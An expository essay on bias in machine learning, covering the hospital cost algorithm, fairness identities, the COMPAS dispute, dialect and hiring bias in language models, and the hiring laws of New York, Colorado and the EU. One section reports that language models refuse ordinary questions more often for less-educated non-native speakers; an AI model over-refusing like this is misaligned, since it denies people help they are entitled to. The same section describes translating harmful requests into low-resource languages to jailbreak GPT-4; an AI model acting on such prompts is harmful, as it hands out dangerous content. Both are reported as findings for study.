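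Outsiders cannot rely on a developer's filtering unless they know what it removed. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Moonshot has published scores with and without its filtering, and Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison.

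## How bias arises and how it is measured

Safeguards against misuse look for harmful requests, but bias can arise even when the request is harmless, as with the well-meaning recruiter whose tool marked women down. Preventing such bias requires finding its source and measuring its size. Measuring it involves a value judgment, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict.

### Where bias enters

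The phrase "biased data" covers several faults that need different repairs. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's because it was trained on too few pictures of women. It improves when she adds more. Her colleague has built a tool that predicts who will suit a job, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it gives women lower scores. Adding more data on women doesn't help him, because the ratings themselves are unfair.

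Data can also be accurate and complete but reflect past discrimination. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have matched the facts while reinforcing the idea that women don't run companies. Google changed its results to show more women. More data of the same kind won't settle whether an accurate record is biased, because the answer depends partly on what people assume about the groups in it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes two opposed assumptions. One is that the data fairly reflects what individuals can do, so differences between groups are legitimate grounds for treating them differently. The other is that all groups have the same potential, so a difference in the data must come from unequal chances or bad measurement.

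Unrepresentative data is easier to recognise. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Image classifiers trained on it were worse at recognising a bridegroom, for example, in pictures from Pakistan or India. If the test data underrepresents the same groups, developers may never notice the fault. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the faces in one common test of face-analysis software. A program that failed on all of them and got everyone else right would have scored 95.6%.

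Even a perfectly representative sample can produce a biased system because of the training objective, the quantity the algorithm is designed to minimise, which is usually the average error over everyone. Suppose 95% of patients belong to a majority group and 5% to a minority. One model is wrong about 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority, which averages 6.25%. Another is wrong about 6% and 12%, which averages 6.3%. Training will favour the first model because its average error is slightly lower, even though it is wrong about more than twice as much of the minority. A single model may also fit badly if the same measurement means different things in different groups. For example, doctors diagnose diabetes partly from HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, but its levels vary with ethnicity and sex in complicated ways.

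Another source of bias is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Developers often can't get a record of what they care about, so they use a stand-in, such as arrests in place of crimes or grades in place of a student's success. If the stand-in is merely imprecise, enough data will average out the errors, but not if it's wrong in different ways for different groups. If a factory watches one group of workers more closely, it will record more mistakes by that group, and a model trained on those records may recommend watching that group even more closely.

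Human raters can also introduce bias. If a company trains a hiring tool on supervisors' ratings, the tool learns to predict whom supervisors like, and it also learns any prejudice reflected in those ratings. Language-model developers also depend on raters when they reward a model for giving answers that people prefer.

Finally, people may use an otherwise sound system for a purpose it wasn't built for. Some courts have used tools that predict future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be, even though a person's chance of committing another crime doesn't measure how much punishment they deserve for the last one.

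### Cost as a stand-in for need

A case from American health care shows how much harm a reasonable-looking label can do. Many hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use software to find the patients who should benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

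The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but at that score Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The bias came from the label, which is the outcome an algorithm is trained to predict. The manufacturer had chosen the next year's medical costs, and the algorithm predicted these about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so predicting costs accurately meant underestimating their need relative to White patients. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients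 can find it harder to reach a clinic or get time off work, and Black patients often have less trust in doctors and receive worse treatment from them.

To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the scores came out, which would not be available when scoring patients in practice. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different labels, and examined the 3% of patients each ranked highest.

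| What the algorithm learned to predict | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model's forecasts of spending less accurate, which matters much less to patients than to insurers.

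Human review is a common safeguard for automated decisions, but the doctors who made the final decisions on enrolment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost. Under the original label, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The repair used existing statistical techniques, but it needed outsiders who could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and companies rarely give anyone that access.

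### Harms of allocation and representation

The hospital's algorithm caused a harm of allocation, in which a group misses out on an opportunity or resource such as medical care, a job or a loan. A harm of representation occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that shows more advertisements for criminal records when people search for African American names. The advertisements cause a harm of representation by associating Black people with crime, and they also cause a harm of allocation if a lender turns down a borrower after seeing them.

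Bias is easier to measure in allocation than in representation because allocation produces decisions that people can count. To measure bias in representation, someone must first decide what a fair portrayal would be, such as whether an image search for "CEO" should show 5% women, 50%, or something in between. People can't make that decision with a formula, and most formal measures of fairness deal only with allocation.

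### Comparing selection rates

The simplest measure compares how often each group gets the job, loan or place.

Selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

In their 1978 guidelines on hiring, American agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a company hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. This is below 0.80, so it counts as evidence of "adverse impact", though it doesn't prove discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the employer must then show that the procedure is related to the job and necessary for the business. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, has been moving to withdraw the guidelines.

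The four-fifths rule is easy to apply but crude. If a fair process gives ten men and ten women each a 50% chance of selection, one group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the other's about 56% of the time by luck alone, so small employers also need a test of statistical significance. The rule can also miss large differences. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.97, which passes, even though the bank rejects the second group two and a half times as often.

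More seriously, selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. An employer could pass a test based on selection rates while choosing the best men and picking women at random. To detect this, someone has to count the mistakes made for each group.

### Counting mistakes

Some tools flag people as likely to have a certain outcome, such as an illness or a new arrest. Such a tool correctly flags some of the people who have the outcome, misses others, and wrongly flags some people who don't have it. Three rates describe how well it performs.

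- False-positive rate (FPR) = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone without the outcome
- False-negative rate (FNR) = people missed ÷ everyone with the outcome
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = people rightly flagged ÷ everyone flagged

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives in a few steps an equation that shows why all three usually cannot be the same for every group, even though that seems a reasonable goal.

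Take a group of N people and call the share who truly have the outcome p. Then pN people have it, and the tool flags all of them except those it misses:

Rightly flagged = pN × (1 − FNR)

The other (1 − p)N people don't have the outcome, and the tool flags some of them too:

Wrongly flagged = (1 − p)N × FPR

By the definition of PPV, a share PPV of all flags are right and a share 1 − PPV are wrong. So for every right flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones:

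(1 − p)N × FPR = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 800 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 400 | 160 |
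| Rightly flagged | 280 | 112 |
| Missed | 120 | 48 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 28 |
| PPV | 280 of 350 = 0.8 | 112 of 140 = 0.8 |
| FNR | 120 of 400 = 0.3 | 48 of 160 = 0.3 |
| FPR | 70 of 400 = 0.175 | 28 of 640 = 0.044 |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of real cases. Because p differs between the groups, no adjustment can equalise the FPR without making the PPV or the FNR unequal. The only useful exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, since its FPR is zero in both groups.

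Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three fairness conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same holds for people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of the outcome. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores assigned by people.

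### The dispute over COMPAS

Both proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of defendants with their arrests over the next two years, treating any score above 4 as a flag. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

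| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (p) | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been flagged as higher-risk. White defendants who went on to commit new offences were more likely than Black ones to have been rated low-risk.

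Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups, as the similar predictive values show. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated. ProPublica replied that this was fairness from the point of view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals would see it very differently.

Both sides' figures came from the same table. With rearrest rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones, the identity means that a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates. By the same identity, if COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for White defendants as for Black ones, the White false-positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the Black rate of 45%.

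Chouldechova found that a large gap remained with a cut-off of 7, which she tested because some critics thought ProPublica's was too low. The gap also remained when she compared defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and current charge. The odds of a false flag were then 1.72 times as high for Black defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment.

ProPublica's data also contained a processing error, which raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This barely affects the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but it changes the predictive values more. If the error rates stay the same, the corrected rearrest rate implies that about 52% of flagged defendants were arrested again, not 61%.

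I think ProPublica was right that the tool's mistakes fell much more heavily on Black defendants who did nothing further wrong. But the gap doesn't by itself show that Northpointe built the tool badly, and closing it would have increased another kind of error. Chouldechova calculated that if the tool kept equal predictive values and lowered the Black false-positive rate to the White level, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to be arrested again, instead of 28%.

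She suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up equal positive predictive values, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Small differences in these values allow quite large changes in the error rates. However, a court would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which many people would consider discrimination in its own right.

### Ways to ease the conflict

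The theorem takes p, the predictions and the decision as given, but people can change all of them.

The measured value of p may be wrong. COMPAS's critics and defenders both used new arrests to stand for new crimes, but Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch 60% of the offenders in one group but 40% in the other. The recorded rates will be 30% and 20%, and the fairness measures will conflict even though the groups reoffend at the same rate. A true record of offences could remove the conflict, but nobody has one, and analysts can't assume that policing explains all of a measured difference.

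Better prediction also helps. If the tool in the earlier example had a PPV of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the false-positive rates would fall to 3.7% and 0.9%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 13 percentage points to under 3. Group A's rate would still be four times group B's, because that ratio depends only on p when the other measures are equal, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged. There may not be enough information to predict crime anywhere near this well.

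Often the most practical step is to change the decision itself. A false positive is terrible if it keeps someone in jail, but fairly harmless if it leads to an offer of drug treatment or extra support. American federal courts have a risk score meant for planning this kind of help. When a score is used this way, false negatives are the worse mistake, because they leave out people who needed the help. Some conflict remains if places are scarce, as in the hospital's programme, because each place given to someone who doesn't need it is lost to someone who does.

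### What a law has to choose

A law that only forbids "bias" in AI lets whoever tests a system choose the measure. Northpointe's tool could have passed an audit of its predictive values and failed one by ProPublica of its false-positive rate. Better instruments alone won't meet the measurement condition, one of the five for making AI safe. Legislators or courts also have to decide which kind of equality they want for each kind of decision.

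Different decisions call for different measures of bias. In the hospital's programme, patients with the same score should have been equally ill. For detention before trial, there is a strong case for limiting false positives, because the person harmed has done nothing to deserve it. American employment law starts with selection rates and then turns to whether the test is relevant to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, puts the central question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

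The available data also limit the choice of measure. An employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so it can't calculate a reliable false-negative rate, but it can count the people it hired. Courts likewise can't learn whether the defendants they keep in jail would have stayed out of trouble if released.

Lawmakers who require equal error rates also need to limit how high those rates can be. Otherwise, a county could equalise its false-positive rates by wrongly flagging more White defendants, which would not help any Black defendants.

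## Bias in language models and what has been done about it

COMPAS and the hospital's tool each produced one score for one purpose, so researchers could check it against later arrests or illnesses. A language model may rate a job applicant, advise a nurse and write a reference, and researchers can seldom check its answers against a later outcome. They therefore mostly use paired tests, sending a model two requests that differ in one detail, such as a name, and comparing the answers. Economists developed this method to study human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate of replies by 2.1 percentage points.

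### Dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models react to African American English when nobody mentions race. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English and asked 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, what sort of person would say each version. They also used unpaired tweets. The adjectives the models linked most strongly with the dialect were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans psychologists had recorded since the 1930s.

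The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. For murderers, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. No court works like this, so these figures measure an association rather than a likely rate of injustice.

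Training with human feedback improved what models wrote when asked directly about African Americans, but had no clear effect on how they responded to African American English. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the usual training examples did not teach models to treat this dialect and Standard American English alike.

Newer models have the same fault. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about matched texts between January and March 2026. On average, the models called the writer hireable 31 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. All 19 models showed this gap, and it was significant in 14 of them. They also called the text professional 77 percentage points less often, though part of that gap may reflect a convention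 about formal writing. The hireability result is harder to justify because the content was identical. However, it comes from only 15 short self-introductions, which Törnberg wrote by applying a list of dialect features, so the gap could be smaller with real applicants.

Employers usually compare applicants, which can make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate paired tweets on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps in ratings between dialects grew when a model was shown both versions of a tweet together, although this did not hold consistently across other versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

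### Hidden associations

A model can pass a direct test of prejudice and still make stereotyped choices. GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the questions in one standard test that invites stereotyped guesses. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore adapted a word-sorting test that psychologists use on people. They might give a model two names, Julia and Ben, with 14 words, half about weddings and half about offices, and ask it to put one of the names beside each word.

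Bias score = share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about offices − 1

The bias score is 0 for an even split and 1 for a complete stereotype. If five of the seven words assigned to each name fit the stereotype, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with about 33,600 prompts and found significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In a related task, GPT-4 tended to suggest the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the White candidate for an executive's.

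The strongest racial results came from the words "black" and "white", which have good and bad meanings unconnected with race. The bias was weaker with African and Arab names, and absent with Asian and Hispanic ones. The tasks also forced a choice that a recruiter would rarely face. The test is therefore better for identifying possible bias to investigate than for measuring harm. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a 2026 study of medical settings, found that such associations persist. The average score on its word test was 0.38, with 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for a DeepSeek model.

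### Why hiring studies disagree

Early studies of hiring had conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to favour White applicants when writing more than 2 million emails telling applicants the outcome of their applications. But when another team had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

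Some of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9, close to the gap among human employers. The 13 later models showed either no racial gap or one of up to 3 points in favour of Black names, and most also favoured women. Developers may have trained newer models against the best-known form of discrimination and overcorrected. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation.

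Measured bias also depends on how a study signals an applicant's identity. In Törnberg's study, Black names made applicants seem 3 points more hireable, while dialect made them seem far less hireable. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history the same but changing the names, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men. When the descriptions were identical, the male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models but not others. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions, and calling that part bias assumes that they should not affect pay.

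Context can reverse the direction of a model's bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that inclusive language in a job advertisement led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove these gaps.

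The test itself can also create or hide a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models always ranked candidates with identical files as equal and usually described the request as a fairness test, so the researchers disguised the comparison by mixing files of different quality. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any group difference they measured.

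| Study | Models | Clue to identity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Name | White names ahead by 2.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | Name | No gap, or Black names ahead by up to 3.0 points |
| Karvonen and Marks | Models given realistic context | Race and gender | Black and female candidates ahead by up to 12 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Five mostly older models | Name, pronouns, wording | Men's salary estimates 1.0–2.8% higher |
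| Törnberg | 19 models | Dialect | African American English behind by 31 points |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five current models | Name | No reliable gap |

A name alone seems to make little difference to current models' decisions in a plain screening task. In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with an interval that excluded anything much above half a point. Dialect and realistic context deserve more attention because the gaps there are larger and a test that only swaps names will miss them.

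### Medical advice

Doctors in the United States have long given Black patients less pain relief than White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether models do the same. They gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56 cases under eight combinations of race and sex. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference. Pain ratings were practically equal, though the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in opioid decisions.

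The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. One model setup gave a White male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers, while another gave the same patient that dose in 93%. A hospital could therefore use a model that passes tests of racial fairness and still treat pain badly for patients of every race.

Earlier medical tests found more bias, but many did not check how often a model gives a different answer when the same question is repeated. In one set, five commercial models changed their triage decision in 10% to 44% of cases when only the patient's gender changed. In a separate study of other clinical decisions, six models changed their answer 2.5% to 24% of the time when the question was repeated exactly. Some of the apparent bias at the lower end may therefore be noise. Young and Matthews also cite a triage study that found harmful changes when a patient's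 file mentioned homelessness, drug use or psychiatric history, but none for race, so testing only for race and sex would miss the harm to those patients.

### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

Companies often answer worries about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this safeguard in 2025 with 528 people, who chose among equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, they chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) cites this result as a warning to personnel departments.

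The participants were online volunteers, and a recruiter who knows the job might resist the bias more. But the doctors who reviewed the hospital algorithm's choices also corrected little of its bias. In Wilson's experiment, people who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit a stereotype, but most of the problem remained.

### Political bias

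Developers measure political bias by checking whether a model treats opposing sides alike. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for essays defending a Democratic policy and its Republican counterpart. A Claude model then graded whether the tested model answered both requests equally readily and thoroughly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

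OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, used about 500 questions with different political slants. Graders looked for faults such as giving the model's own opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 1,000 were political, up to a tenth of political replies could be biased.

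One objection to such tests is that the company chooses the topics and often uses its own model to grade the answers. Another is that equal treatment can mislead where the evidence favours one side, as with the claim that vaccines cause autism. Ordinary users may also see a slant that the tests miss. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents, often including Democrats, perceived a left-wing slant in nearly all the models. These ratings don't prove that the models are biased, but perceived bias matters in a product that over a billion people use.

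In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order cited a real error, in which an image model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. A government may reasonably set terms for what it buys, but the order also named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma to avoid, so its definition of neutrality favors one side of a current political dispute. Under guidance issued in December 2025, agencies mostly ask suppliers for documents and a way for users to report bad answers, and it is easier to check whether a supplier has provided these than whether a model is neutral.

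### Unequal refusals

Safeguards can also work better for some people than for others. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Attackers can exploit such a gap, and it leaves speakers of those languages with weaker protection.

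Models refuse other people too often. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus declined to answer nearly 11% of ordinary test questions when the user's profile described a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no profile. These tests used models that are now old, so they are better evidence of which faults to look for than of how common those faults are today.

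Refusals can also conceal bias from auditors. In Törnberg's study of names, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only 70% of the questions, mainly because its safeguards blocked the ones about negative traits. Nobody can tell from those answers how the model would have treated people on the other 30%.

### Remedies and their limits

Balancing the training data means adding text from groups that it underrepresents. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because quality filters remove it. Adding more should help models understand the dialect but won't necessarily remove the stereotypes, since the web also contains parodies of it. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models understood the dialect better but associated it with worse traits.

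Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can target a specific fault. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them. Training against one measured gap can also create the opposite gap, which may be why newer models favour Black names.

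Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal calculations. They found directions in its activations that correlated with race and gender, and neutralised them as the model ran. This usually cut the hiring gaps to under 1 percentage point and never left more than 2.5, with little loss of general ability. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model can't apply it. It also corrects only for characteristics that someone thought to look for.

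Deleting names from applications is simpler, but other details in a résumé, such as cultural markers, can still suggest who wrote it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines the bias that enters through these markers in anonymised résumés. Asking the model to explain its choice is not a reliable remedy, because it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with that choice.

The most dependable approach is to test the whole decision process, with the actual model, instructions, job advertisement and reviewers. An employer can repeat identical requests to measure noise, shuffle the order of candidates, and plant a known bias to see whether the test detects it. This costs more than buying a model with a good score, and the employer has to repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

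### What laws have achieved

Biased hiring software is a good test of whether rules work, because regulators have known about it for years. Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The summary compares selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't cover age or disability.

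Few employers published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

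Like the four-fifths rule, the published ratios can hide large differences. Because auditors use real applicants, they also can't tell from the ratio alone whether a gap comes from the tool or from differences in qualifications.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their AI systems, but it never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed it on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law that begins on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026), companies must tell people when they use automated technology in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. They must give anyone who gets a bad result a plain explanation within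 30 days, and that person can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review".

Human review could catch a false record, but Wilson's experiment suggests it will be much worse at catching bias, especially if the reviewer sees the machine's recommendation first. The law applies only where technology "materially" influences a decision, and in August the attorney general was still consulting on how low to set that threshold. A high threshold would recreate New York's loophole. Individuals can't sue under the law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation.

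The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least a year to comply after the rules are final. Businesses do need to know the rules before they can follow them. But biased screening is rarely intentional, so the most common violations may also go unpunished at first. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules.

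The European Union has also postponed the main duties in its AI Act. The Act classes systems for recruitment, credit and other sensitive uses as high-risk, and requires their makers to examine training data for bias and design for human oversight. These duties were due in August 2026. An amendment that year moved them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk duties excessive, complains that the amendment delayed them without fixing them. The delay also works against people who want strict rules, because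 applicants must wait another 16 months for protection.

Older laws against discrimination already apply, and one lawsuit is testing how far they extend. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the company's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs. In 2024 the court held that a supplier could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, and in 2025 it let older applicants pursue age claims together. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims.

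The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and Mobley has already waited three years. But the suit covers age and disability, which New York's audits leave out, and it doesn't depend on an employer admitting that its tool falls under a special law. It could also give the plaintiffs access to the records of a commercial screening system and the people it rejected, which researchers almost never get.

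## What safety research programmes work on

A court can order a company such as Workday to produce its records, but most safety researchers cannot. Those who don't work for a developer study what developers let them see, so the field's findings depend a good deal on who pays the researchers and who gives them access.

### Who does the work

Anthropic is one example of how a large developer divides safety research among teams. Its *Alignment* page describes a team that trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether it stays that way. *Frontier Red Team* describes another that looks for the limits of what the models can do, mainly in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous operation. *Societal Impacts* covers a group that studies how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. The company also has a team for interpretability, the study of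 what happens inside a model as it computes. By contrast, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

The British government spends unusually heavily on AI safety research. AISI reports annual funding of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release, researches safeguards and offers more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. One £5 million scheme offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI has trouble matching companies' pay. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that salaries below senior leadership reach at most £145,000, and that many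 employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages.

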